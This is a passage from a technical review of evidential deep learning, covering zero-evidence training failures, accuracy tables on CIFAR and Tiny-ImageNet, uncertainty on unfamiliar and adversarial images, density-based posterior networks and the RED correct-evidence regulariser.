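|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| SoftPlus | 29,483 | 62 | 37.60 |
| Exponential | 48,318 | 51 | 2.59 |

The ReLU network scored exactly 1% in all three runs, the same as predicting one class every time. With SoftPlus, 41% of the training images had more than 0.01 units per class, and the test accuracy was 38%. The two figures would be close if the network had learned only from those images, but they support this only indirectly, because the first is for training images and the second is for test images.

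The exponential activation left 97% of the images at or below the threshold, compared with 59% for SoftPlus, even though Pandey and Yu state that the exponential has the smallest zero-evidence region. Their discussion of the counts gives the percentages for ReLU and SoftPlus but omits the exponential's.

The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the size of the region depends on which logits give almost no evidence, while the count depends on where training moves the logits. A small zero-evidence region does not protect a network from a strong penalty, since the exponential strengthens the penalty as well as the loss. If all hundred logits are 0, the penalty's derivative for a wrong logit is about twice as large with the exponential (0.15) as with SoftPlus (0.07), while the loss's derivative for the labelled logit is only 1.7 times as large.

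The counts also don't show that zero evidence caused the low accuracy. A network that fails to learn for some other reason would also end near zero evidence under a strong penalty, because producing evidence would only raise its total loss. Pandey and colleagues are more careful in 2025, writing that low accuracy "coincides with" many training images being in or near the zero-evidence region.

Their later paper also reports a much higher accuracy for what appears to be the same setting. With the marginal likelihood loss, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and, by default, the exponential, the network reached 34.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.59% in 2023. Its expected calibration error was 1.6%, which Pandey and colleagues call deceptively low because the network gave near-uniform predictions for many images. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so it must have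 been between about 33% and 36%, which is too high for the predictions to have been near-uniform for every image.

Pandey and Yu separately plotted 500 training images for a ReLU network trained with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. The zero-evidence images were scattered among the others. However, ReLU networks reached only about 20% accuracy in that setting, so their features may not have separated any groups well.

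### Accuracy by activation and loss

Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ removes the penalty and leaves only the effects of the activation and the loss. The table gives the 2023 test accuracies as percentages, with the standard deviation over three runs where it exceeds one percentage point. Softmax reached 95.43% on CIFAR-10 and 75.67% on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and loss | ReLU | SoftPlus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
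| CIFAR-10, marginal likelihood | 43.83 ± 14.60 | 95.19 | 95.35 |
| CIFAR-10, expected cross-entropy | 79.19 ± 16.06 | 95.32 | 95.38 |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 95.43 | 95.35 | 95.10 |
| CIFAR-100, marginal likelihood | 56.69 ± 5.83 | 73.85 | 76.25 |
| CIFAR-100, expected cross-entropy | 66.37 ± 3.47 | 73.73 | 75.91 |
| CIFAR-100, squared error | 35.76 ± 2.81 | 20.45 ± 1.41 | 75.70 |

ReLU with squared error matched softmax on CIFAR-10, although the same combination got stuck on four digits. With 50,000 images, training on other examples can apparently raise the evidence of most stuck ones above zero. ReLU failed on CIFAR-10 only with the two logarithmic losses, so the bounded squared-error loss cannot be the cause of those failures.

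On CIFAR-100, however, squared error did badly with ReLU and even worse with SoftPlus, although SoftPlus never gives exactly zero evidence. It matched softmax when used with the exponential, so a bounded loss does not by itself prevent learning. The poor results are more probably due to the size of the logits that the network must produce. With a hundred classes, a probability of 0.9 requires 890 units of evidence. That takes a logit of about 890 under ReLU or SoftPlus but only 6.8 under the exponential, and squared error provides a very small gradient for reaching such large logits. This difficulty would exist even if no example reached zero evidence.

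Both papers' main comparisons use the marginal likelihood loss. Those in the 2023 paper include a penalty of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, both papers used a Swin Transformer, a larger image network.

| Dataset | Paper | ReLU | SoftPlus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 41.43 ± 19.60 | 95.18 | 95.11 |
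| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | 19.50 ± 13.44 | 95.15 | 95.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 61.27 ± 3.79 | 74.48 | 76.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2025 | 55.50 ± 3.90 | 75.61 | 75.76 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2023 | 85.25 | 85.15 | 89.93 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2025 | 33.08 ± 0.94 | 90.25 | 90.01 |

The exponential's advantage over SoftPlus had almost disappeared by 2025. This fits the gradient analysis, since the two slopes are nearly equal close to zero evidence. ReLU's score on Tiny-ImageNet fell by 52 points between the papers, although both used the same type of network, so other details of training must have a large effect.

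The mean and standard deviation of the three CIFAR-10 runs also limit how accurate the best run can have been. The best run reached at most about 69% in 2023 and 38.5% in 2025. Two runs at 10% and one at 38.5% would give exactly the 2025 figures. If those were the results, two networks never rose above chance, while a third learned something from a different random start.

This can happen if a class's logit becomes negative for every image. No image can then raise it directly, and the network never predicts that class. A network with four working classes out of ten could reach at most 40% accuracy. Measuring the accuracy on each class would test this explanation.

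### Accuracy as the penalty grows

Pandey and Yu also varied $\lambda_1$. The table gives their mean test accuracies on CIFAR-100, as percentages.

| Loss and activation | $\lambda_1=0$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood, ReLU | 56.69 | 61.27 | 54.20 | 20.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marginal likelihood, SoftPlus | 73.85 | 74.48 | 75.56 | 75.67 | 37.60 | 1.57 |
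| Marginal likelihood, exponential | 76.25 | 76.12 | 76.02 | 72.72 | 2.59 | 0.97 |
| Expected cross-entropy, ReLU | 66.37 | 68.62 | 71.94 | 67.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected cross-entropy, SoftPlus | 73.73 | 74.44 | 75.45 | 75.75 | 73.10 | 52.99 |
| Expected cross-entropy, exponential | 75.91 | 76.23 | 75.95 | 74.02 | 37.36 | 12.94 |
| Squared error, ReLU | 35.76 | 31.49 | 13.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
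| Squared error, SoftPlus | 20.45 | 15.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error, exponential | 75.70 | 42.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weak penalty can improve accuracy. With SoftPlus and either logarithmic loss, accuracy rose about two points as the penalty weight increased from 0 to 0.1. At higher weights, every combination of activation and loss lost accuracy, and most fell to chance.

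Squared error failed at much lower penalty weights than the other losses, consistent with the calculation for the untrained network. With the exponential, a weight of 0.001 cut accuracy from 75.70% to 42.95%. Pandey and Yu use the lower figure to argue that a bounded loss restricts learning, but the same loss did as well as softmax without the penalty. Its gradient is small, so the penalty easily dominates, as they acknowledge when discussing MNIST.

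The penalty affected expected cross-entropy least. At $\lambda_1 = 1$ with SoftPlus, expected cross-entropy reached 73.10% accuracy, compared with 37.60% for the marginal likelihood loss. The two losses are almost interchangeable when evidence is plentiful, but near zero evidence, the derivative of expected cross-entropy for the labelled class is about 1.6 times as large.

Training on CIFAR-10 still worked with a stronger penalty, again as the calculation suggests. With the marginal likelihood loss, SoftPlus and the exponential reached about 94% accuracy or more at $\lambda_1 = 1$, but only 32% and 23% at $\lambda_1 = 10$. The original 2018 combination of ReLU, squared error and $\lambda_1 = 1$ reached 97.41% on MNIST, but only 49.68% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 29 points, and 1.00% on CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes.

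Accuracy can collapse even with few classes when training data are scarce. In a test with five classes and one labelled image per class, raising $\lambda_1$ from 0 to 1 cut accuracy from 57.11% to 27.43% with the exponential and from 51.60% to 43.81% with SoftPlus. With ReLU, it fell from 38.78% to 20.00%, which is chance. Pandey and colleagues report a similar failure with $\lambda_1 = 1$ on a hundred classes with five images each, where ReLU reached 1% accuracy, SoftPlus 48% and the exponential 49%.

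Pandey and Yu attribute the loss of accuracy to training images moving into or near the zero-evidence region. They report counts only for $\lambda_1 = 1$, so the counts do not show how many images had lost their evidence at the values of $\lambda_1$ where accuracy began to fall.

### Results from other groups

*TEDL*, a 2022 Microsoft paper by Li, Shen and Charles, independently described the ReLU failure a year before the gradient proof. They trained a language model as an evidential classifier, with ReLU evidence, squared error and the KL penalty, to predict whether an advertisement was relevant to a search query. Its AUROC was well below that of a network trained with cross-entropy, and increasing the training data from 1 million to 500 million examples did not close the gap.

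Li and colleagues also varied how much the penalty's weight rose each epoch, keeping its maximum at 1. When the weight rose by 0.1 per epoch, reaching the maximum after ten epochs, the network learned. At 0.5 per epoch, it showed no sign of improvement. At 0.75, the weight reached its maximum after two epochs, every output became zero, and the AUROC was close to that of random guessing. Only the pace changed, so these results support the idea that a network must learn useful features before the penalty becomes strong.

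Li and colleagues instead suggest that the gradient of the KL penalty can grow without limit and destabilise training. This seems unlikely for a ReLU network, because its evidence is non-negative and, by the formula given earlier, the penalty's derivative for any wrong class then lies between −1 and 1.

Li and colleagues fixed the failure by training first with cross-entropy and then switching to the evidential loss. They also replaced ReLU with ELU, which equals $e^{o} - 1$ for negative logits. If 1 is still added to the evidence, the concentration parameter becomes $e^{o}$ and the gradient no longer fades as the logit falls, but the evidence is negative for these logits. With both changes, the failure did not recur even with the fastest schedule. Because they changed the starting weights and the activation together, their results do not show which change mattered.

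ReLU was also the unstable choice in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, which used squared error without a penalty. Their ReLU networks still had a much higher average accuracy than Pandey and Yu's, which used the marginal likelihood loss.

With SoftPlus, Hayta and colleagues found no collapse on their spoken-word task. With either loss, their standard evidential networks were within one percentage point of softmax's 97.2% accuracy, and cross-entropy was about as accurate with the penalty as without it. They raised the penalty to its full weight of 1 over hundreds of epochs, while Pandey and Yu did so over ten. The slower schedule may explain why the results differ from those on CIFAR-100, but the data and the number of classes also differ.

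The case that zero evidence causes the damage is therefore strongest for ReLU, where two groups saw outputs fall to zero and stay there. For SoftPlus and the exponential, the failures under a strong penalty could also come from the loss, the schedule or the starting weights. An experiment to separate these causes would have to hold all three fixed, restore the gradient only at low evidence, and check whether the images the network then learns are the ones that had lost their evidence.

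## When unfamiliar inputs receive little evidence, and when they receive much

A digit classifier should report no evidence for any class when shown a cat, even though zero evidence is a problem during training, where it prevents the network from learning from an image. Whether the classifier does report zero evidence for the cat depends on how its learned features respond to a kind of image it wasn't trained on.

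### How an unfamiliar input can end up with no evidence

The last layer computes each logit from a vector of features $h$, which are non-negative when they come from ReLU units:

$$o_k = w_k^{\top} h + b_k$$

A feature might have a large value when the image contains a closed loop and zero otherwise. If an input activates no features, $h = 0$ and each logit equals its bias $b_k$. Negative biases then give zero evidence under ReLU, but SoftPlus and the exponential give close to zero evidence only when the biases are about −5 or lower. If the biases were all +1, a ten-class ReLU network would give such an input a vacuity of only 0.5.

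The misleading-evidence penalty tends to lower the biases. A class's bias affects every image, and the class is wrong for most of them, so lowering the bias usually reduces the penalty. A class then gets evidence only when its features are active enough to outweigh the negative bias.

The penalty also trains the network to output little evidence for examples it misclassifies. Most of these lie between classes, like the sixes with large loops. This training helps with an unfamiliar input only if the input activates a similar mixture of features, so it does not help with a letter B that activates only the features of an 8.

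*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) shows this pattern on a toy problem in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. Both a softmax network and a standard evidential network were uncertain mainly along the boundary between the crescents. Their uncertainty was low elsewhere, including at a separate group of points unlike any in the training data.

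The loss allows this because it is a sum over training inputs. Two networks that give the same evidence on every training image have the same loss, even if one gives no evidence for an image of a cat and the other gives thousands of units. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) make the same point in *Posterior Network* about Malinin and Gales's prior networks. The total of the pseudo-counts over all possible inputs has no upper limit and can far exceed the number of training examples.

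### Evidence along a ray

For networks built from ReLU units, it is possible to work out what happens very far from the data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Consider the inputs $t x$ for a fixed $x$ and growing $t$, which form a ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so the ray crosses only finitely many boundaries. After the last one, each logit follows a straight line:

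$$o_k(t x) = s_k t + a_k$$

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this fact to analyse softmax. As an input moves farther from the training data, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and every other logit grows without limit, so the probability of that class tends to one. This happens in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region. Rescaling the logits by a fixed temperature does not prevent it.

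The same lines determine the evidence. If every slope $s_k$ is negative, the evidence for every class falls to zero, as intended. If any slope is positive, the evidence for that class grows without limit and the vacuity tends to zero. The table shows one such ray for three classes with logits $2t-10$, $t-10$ and $-t-10$.

| Distance $t$ | Vacuity, ReLU | Highest probability, ReLU | Vacuity, exponential | Highest probability, exponential |
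|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.999 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks correctly give little evidence for an input at distance 2, but they give a lot for one at distance 100. A network could therefore pass a test on moderately unfamiliar inputs and still fail on more unfamiliar ones. If ten slopes had independent random signs, like the logits of an untrained network, all ten would be negative only about once in a thousand cases. After training, the slopes are not independent or evenly split between positive and negative, but nothing in the loss makes them all negative.

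Under ReLU, the probabilities settle at two thirds and one third, in proportion to the positive slopes. Their entropy stays at 58% of its maximum while the vacuity goes to zero. Scoring uncertainty by entropy can therefore miss this growth in evidence.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem also does not cover networks with attention layers, which are not piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks behave differently. These networks compute logits from terms that decay with distance from the training points, so far away every logit tends to zero and softmax becomes uniform. With an evidential output, logits of zero give no evidence under ReLU, but an exponential would also need a negative bias to bring the evidence close to zero, because exp(0) = 1.

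The predicted failure does occur with tables of measurements, which have no fixed range. In *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on records of Titanic passengers and then gave them rows from a dataset on forest fires. With ReLU evidence, the median vacuity was 0.57 on Titanic test records and 0.0033 on the forest fires. For two classes, this means that evidence rose from about 1.5 units to about 600. With SoftPlus, the median vacuity fell from 0.54 to 0.012.

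The two tables have unrelated columns, so this is an extreme test, and the result may depend heavily on the numerical scale of the inputs. Still, vacuity fell when it should have risen. Hoblos and colleagues propose an alternative that makes 100 passes with dropout and computes a Dirichlet strength from how much the softmax probabilities vary. Its median uncertainty rose, as it should, from 0.026 to 2.0, but a value above 1 cannot be a share of belief mass.

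### The 2018 tests

Sensoy and colleagues had reported much more encouraging results. They tested their digit classifier on letters from notMNIST. They trained their photograph classifier on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, then tested it on aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. No prediction could be right, so the ideal output was a uniform distribution, with an entropy of $\log 10 = 2.30$ for the digit classifier and $\log 5 = 1.61$ for the photograph classifier.

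The evidential network came closest to this ideal in both tests, but the paper shows the results only as curves, without numerical values, and the entropy scores do not measure vacuity. The earlier test with the rotated 1 used a single image.

They also tested adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes such an image in one step, by moving every pixel a small distance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

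$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

Sensoy and colleagues computed adversarial images for each network from that network's own weights. They left out the deep ensemble, whose training had included adversarial images. On digits, Monte Carlo dropout kept the highest accuracy as the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ grew, but it gave its wrong predictions high confidence. The evidential network made more mistakes, and its wrong predictions had high entropy. The networks trained on photographs showed the same difference in confidence.

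The attack may have been weaker against the evidential network than against the others. Its gradient passes through the slope of the activation, which under ReLU is zero for every class with a negative logit. If a digit has evidence only for its correct class, the attack can use the gradient to reduce that evidence, but not to create evidence for another class. Reducing it leads towards zero evidence and a uniform prediction. Against softmax, the gradient also includes the other classes, so one step can raise the score of a particular rival. Some of the uncertainty in the 2018 results could therefore come from the gradients missing from the attack.

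### Stronger attacks

A later test used the exponential activation, which avoids this problem because its slope is never exactly zero. Pandey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the marginal likelihood loss for 200 epochs and attacked them with FGSM at increasing strengths. Without the misleading-evidence penalty, accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger but vacuity stayed low, so the network made more errors while still reporting plenty of evidence. A heavier penalty made vacuity rise under attack, but it also lowered accuracy. The results are plotted as curves without numerical values, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost for a given rise in vacuity.

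Chen and colleagues found that dropping the penalty improved the detection of unfamiliar images, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests measure different things. Detection scores depend on how vacuity ranks the images, so a network can score well with a vacuity of 0.001 on familiar images and 0.002 on unfamiliar ones. Someone who uses vacuity as a warning needs the value itself to be high, and the penalty may help with that even where it harms the ranking. An adversarial image also differs from a natural photograph of something new because the attacker has chosen it to activate the features of a wrong class.

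*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest study of attacks on Dirichlet models. It compares the standard evidential network with a prior network, which trains on unfamiliar examples, a posterior network, which uses a density model, and a network trained to imitate an ensemble. The main attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a chosen radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.009.

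The first attacks targeted the predicted class, not the uncertainty, and the test was whether differential entropy could separate attacked images from the originals. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an AUPR of 50 and a completely reversed ranking gives about 31. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network did no better than guessing, scoring 48.4 at a radius of 0.1 and 42.5 at a radius of 4. The posterior network reached 66.9 at a radius of 0.2 but fell to 31.2 at a radius of 4, where nearly every attacked image looked more familiar than nearly every original. The posterior network and the network trained to imitate an ensemble did better against single-step FGSM, which is another reason for caution about the 2018 result.

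The study also reports that, under attack, certainty no longer indicates which predictions are correct. For the evidential network, the AUPR fell from 97.9 to 10.2 at an attack radius of 0.5. Much of that fall is unavoidable, because the scores make sense only if correct predictions are the positive class, and AUPR tends to drop when a successful attack leaves few of them.

A second kind of attack targeted the uncertainty directly. It altered either familiar images to make them look unfamiliar or unfamiliar images to make them look familiar. The table gives the AUPR for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN by differential entropy.

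| Model | No attack | Familiar attacked, radius 0.1 | Familiar attacked, radius 0.5 | Unfamiliar attacked, radius 0.1 | Unfamiliar attacked, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 34.6 |
| Prior network | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| Posterior network | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Imitation of an ensemble | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 72.0 | 20.8 |

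The lowest score in these tests is 15.4, which is what a completely reversed ranking would give on the full test sets, with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as the positive class and 26,032 SVHN images as the negative class. Guessing would score about 28 on those sets. At a radius of 0.5, most of the models already did worse than guessing.

Kopetzki and colleagues tried to repair this by adding attacked or noisy images to the training data. They tested the result with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times, takes the majority decision and proves that no change within some radius can reverse it. At the lowest noise level, the ordinary evidential network gave provably stable and correct decisions for 53% of the familiar images and 55% of the unfamiliar ones. Training with noise raised these to 59% and 93%. Training with attacks on the predicted class raised the figure for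 unfamiliar images to 97% but lowered the figure for familiar ones to 29%. The other models showed similar trade-offs.

### Training on unfamiliar examples

The most direct remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs in the loss. Prior networks do this with two target distributions, a peaked Dirichlet for a labelled example and a flat one for an unfamiliar input:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}+\nu\,y),\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1}),\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\Big]$$

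Here $y$ is the label vector, $\nu$ is the evidence the designer wants for the labelled class, $\gamma$ weights the unfamiliar examples, and $D$ is the KL divergence. Malinin and Gales measured the divergence from the target to the output. Later versions reverse the direction, which works better. The second term is lowest when an unfamiliar input receives zero evidence. A gradient that fades there is harmless because the network has nothing more to learn from that input.

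The designer's choice of $\nu$ sets the scale of the uncertainty. Kopetzki and colleagues give 10 as the usual target for the labelled class's parameter. With ten classes, a perfectly fitted familiar image would then have a vacuity of 0.53, compared with 0.01 for a target of 1,000.

Choosing the unfamiliar examples is a harder problem. Charpentier and colleagues object that real applications rarely supply them, and that no finite collection can represent everything outside the training data. When they trained a prior network on digits, with random noise as the unfamiliar examples, it grew more confident in regions far from the digits.

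Hein and colleagues found the same problem in softmax networks that they trained to give flat predictions on noise images. The networks were still confident on slightly altered versions of the noise. The researchers therefore searched around each noise image for the alteration that produced the most confidence, and trained on that instead. This lowered confidence on noise and on several unrelated image collections, but it requires a new search for every noise image at every training step.

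### Counting evidence with a density model

Posterior networks need no unfamiliar examples. An encoder network $f$ turns the input into a short vector $z = f(x)$, and a density model estimates how thickly the training examples of each class lie around that point. The evidence is the density multiplied by the number of training examples $N_c$ in the class:

$$e_c(x) = N_c\,p(z \mid c), \qquad \alpha_c = 1 + e_c(x), \qquad \int e_c\,dz = N_c$$

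A density integrates to one, so the total evidence for each class is fixed at its number of examples, and giving more to one region leaves less for the rest. Charpentier and colleagues model the densities with normalising flows, which reshape a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps so that the resulting density can still be computed exactly. They train the encoder and flows together, using the expected cross-entropy and a small reward for keeping the Dirichlet spread out.

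By Bayes' rule, the evidence for a class also equals $N\,p(z)\,p(c \mid z)$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. The factor $N\,p(z)$ measures how familiar the input is, and $p(c \mid z)$ is an ordinary class probability. Natural posterior networks, a later version, estimate a single density for all the data instead of one per class. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) also estimate the two factors separately. They argue that standard evidential networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs because one output has to express both factors.

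These counts don't correspond directly to numbers of training examples, because they are based on a density, which depends on the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the encoder placed a class in a standard bell-shaped cluster, an image at its centre would receive 796 units of evidence in two dimensions, 20 in six and 0.002 in sixteen. The encoder can compensate by tightening the clusters, but the amount of evidence still depends on the design of the latent space as well as the number of examples.

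The gradient also vanishes at zero evidence here. The evidence is the exponential of $\log N_c + \log p(z \mid c)$, so it behaves like an exponential activation applied to the log density. A training example that lands where the density is almost zero therefore produces almost no gradient through its evidence. Charpentier and colleagues found training more stable with a normalisation layer after the encoder, which they say helps place examples where the density is not zero.

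The budget applies to the latent space, where any number of different inputs can share one point and each receive the full evidence there. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trained a posterior network with two latent dimensions so they could plot the result. The density model correctly gave high uncertainty to the empty parts of the plane, but the encoder had mapped the unfamiliar images to the same places as the familiar ones, a fault known as feature collapse.

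Density models do better when an input moves far enough. In the attacks on unfamiliar inputs, Kopetzki and colleagues also used readings from an electric motor, which have no fixed range. The posterior network's AUPR fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at a radius of 0.5, then recovered to 99.4 at a radius of 4. The standard evidential network's AUPR fell from 66.5 to 30.2 at a radius of 0.5 and was still only 32.2 at a radius of 4, as one would expect if its evidence does not fall with distance.

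The density-aware method of Yoon and Kim adds the density after training. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and compute the log density $\ell(x)$ of a new input. They rescale it using the lowest and highest values in the training set, cut it off at 0 and 1, and multiply the logits by the result:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ell(x) - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \exp\big(s(x)\,o_k\big)$$

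This version does not add 1 to the evidence. With logits of 5, −3 and −3, the vacuity is 0.02 when $s = 1$ and 0.24 when $s = 0.5$. When $s = 0$, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the distribution is flat. Yoon and Kim prove that the prediction becomes uniform as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. The ray argument therefore does not apply to their method, provided that distant inputs also have distant features.

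Spectral normalisation, which Yoon and Kim also use here, does not guarantee this condition. It keeps similar inputs from having very different features, but very different inputs can still have the same features, so collapse remains possible.

A single outlier in the training set can also distort the rescaling. Suppose the training log densities run from −500 to 100. An unfamiliar image at −600 gets $s = 0$. If the training set also contained one example at −2,000, the same image would get $s = 0.67$, and the classifier would keep most of its confidence. The rescaling also fails when all the logits are negative, because multiplying them by a smaller $s$ raises the Dirichlet strength instead of lowering it.

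Density estimation can be impractical in large feature spaces. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as unreliable for the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and instead measures the angle between each feature vector and the nearest class average. A standard classifier still gave high probabilities to features far from every class average, while the paper's evidential classifier gave lower ones. So with good features, an evidential classifier can be less confident about unfamiliar inputs without a density model.

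Shen and colleagues compared the approaches using the same base network. The table gives each approach's AUROC (0 to 100) for detecting four kinds of unfamiliar image, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and mutual information as the score. Belief matching, a close relative of the standard method, uses the expected cross-entropy and a penalty on all evidence.

| Method | Provision for unfamiliar inputs | SVHN | Clothing | Tiny-ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
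|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | Trains on CIFAR-100 images | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Posterior network | One density per class | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Natural posterior network | One density for all data | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Belief matching | None | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Standard evidential | None | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |

The methods without a provision for unfamiliar inputs did at least as well as those with one. The prior network's result depends heavily on its architecture. Shen and colleagues found that it improved when they removed batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over each batch of training images. This sensitivity may explain why published results for prior networks disagree so much. The natural posterior network usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. With differential entropy,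 it scored 67.0 on SVHN, which is better than guessing but far behind the rest.

### Evidence as energy

Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that the Dirichlet distribution contributes little to this. They compare them with an earlier kind of detector that assigns each input an energy and trains it to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. With $\beta_k = \exp(o_k)$ from an ordinary classifier, the energy and its training term are

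$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0, E - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E)^2\big]$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the target levels. The detector adds this term to the usual cross-entropy.

If the concentration parameters replace $\beta_k$, the energy is $-\log S$. Since $u = K/S$, this equals $\log u - \log K$, the logarithm of vacuity minus a constant. Energy and vacuity therefore rank inputs in the same order and give the same detection score.

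The training targets also match. For a method that penalises all evidence with weight $\lambda$, the best fit to a consistently labelled image has $\nu = 1/\lambda$ units of evidence, so a weight of 0.0001 gives a target of 10,000 units for every familiar image. With ten classes, the corresponding energies are about −9.2 for familiar images and −2.3 for inputs with no evidence.

Shen and colleagues tested two predictions of this view. The first is that a wider gap between the levels should improve detection, and detection on CIFAR-10 did improve as they lowered $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001. The second is that the exact form of the loss should matter little. When they replaced the loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's concentration parameters and their targets, which doesn't involve a Dirichlet distribution, detection was about as good.

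Shen and colleagues' formula matches the 2018 method less closely. The formula penalises all evidence, including evidence for the labelled class, which the method's own penalty leaves out. The method's loss therefore sets no target for that evidence, so it can keep growing.

An energy-based detector trains on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but most evidential networks train only on familiar ones, so their objective raises evidence on familiar inputs without lowering it on unfamiliar ones. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Shen and colleagues found that belief matching could not distinguish the region of the data from its surroundings, while prior and density-based networks could. On photographs, belief matching outperformed them all. A plausible reason is that a network trained on photographs learns features specific enough to be mostly inactive on other images, whereas the toy problem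 offers little to learn beyond the boundary between the classes.

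## Regularisers that restore learning at zero evidence

Neither the evidential loss nor the misleading-evidence penalty provides a useful gradient for a labelled training example with no evidence. Pandey and Yu therefore add a third term to the training objective, the correct-evidence regulariser, and call the resulting model RED (regularised evidential model).

### A gradient that does not fade

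The term is the logarithm of the evidence for the labelled class, weighted by vacuity:

$$L_{\mathrm{cor}} = -u \log e_y, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Training computes the weight $u$ from the current outputs but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. With the exponential activation, $e_y = \exp(o_y)$, so the logarithm undoes the activation and the term becomes $-u\,o_y$. Its derivatives are

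$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{cor}}}{\partial o_y} = -u, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{cor}}}{\partial o_k} = 0 \quad (k \neq y)$$

At zero evidence the vacuity is 1, so the derivative for the labelled logit is −1, however far that logit has fallen. The full objective in epoch $t$ is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{evid}} + \lambda_1 \min\!\left(1, \frac{t}{10}\right) R_{\mathrm{KL}} + L_{\mathrm{cor}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{evid}}$ is any of the three evidential losses. The new term has no coefficient to tune.

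If training also differentiated the vacuity $u$, a network with a negative logit for the labelled class could lower the term by producing evidence for wrong classes, because any evidence reduces $u$. Holding $u$ constant prevents this, but then no single loss function has these derivatives. Predicting where training will settle therefore means finding outputs at which the gradients balance, rather than a minimum.

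In the earlier ten-class example, where only the labelled logit moves, the regulariser makes learning much faster. When the logits start at −5, the exponential network reaches a probability of one half in 60 steps instead of about 1,700. When they start at −10, it takes 110 steps instead of about 245,000.

Pandey and Yu write that the term becomes insignificant as evidence grows. This is true of its absolute size but not of its size relative to the loss. When the labelled class has all the evidence, the derivative of the marginal likelihood loss for its logit is

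$$-\frac{K-1}{S}\cdot\frac{e_y}{e_y+1}$$

and the regulariser's is $-K/S$. With a hundred classes and 100 units of evidence, these are −0.49 and −0.50. RED therefore roughly doubles the gradient for the labelled class even on examples that the network already classifies well.

The term is weaker when a wrong class has most of the evidence, because vacuity is then low. In a ten-class network with 40 units of evidence for one wrong class and almost none for the labelled class, the derivative is −0.2. It moves towards −1 as the loss and the penalty remove the wrong evidence.

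### Acting on the logit, with a switch

The 2025 paper by Pandey and colleagues generalises the method under the name GRED. It writes the term directly in the logit and turns it off when that logit is positive:

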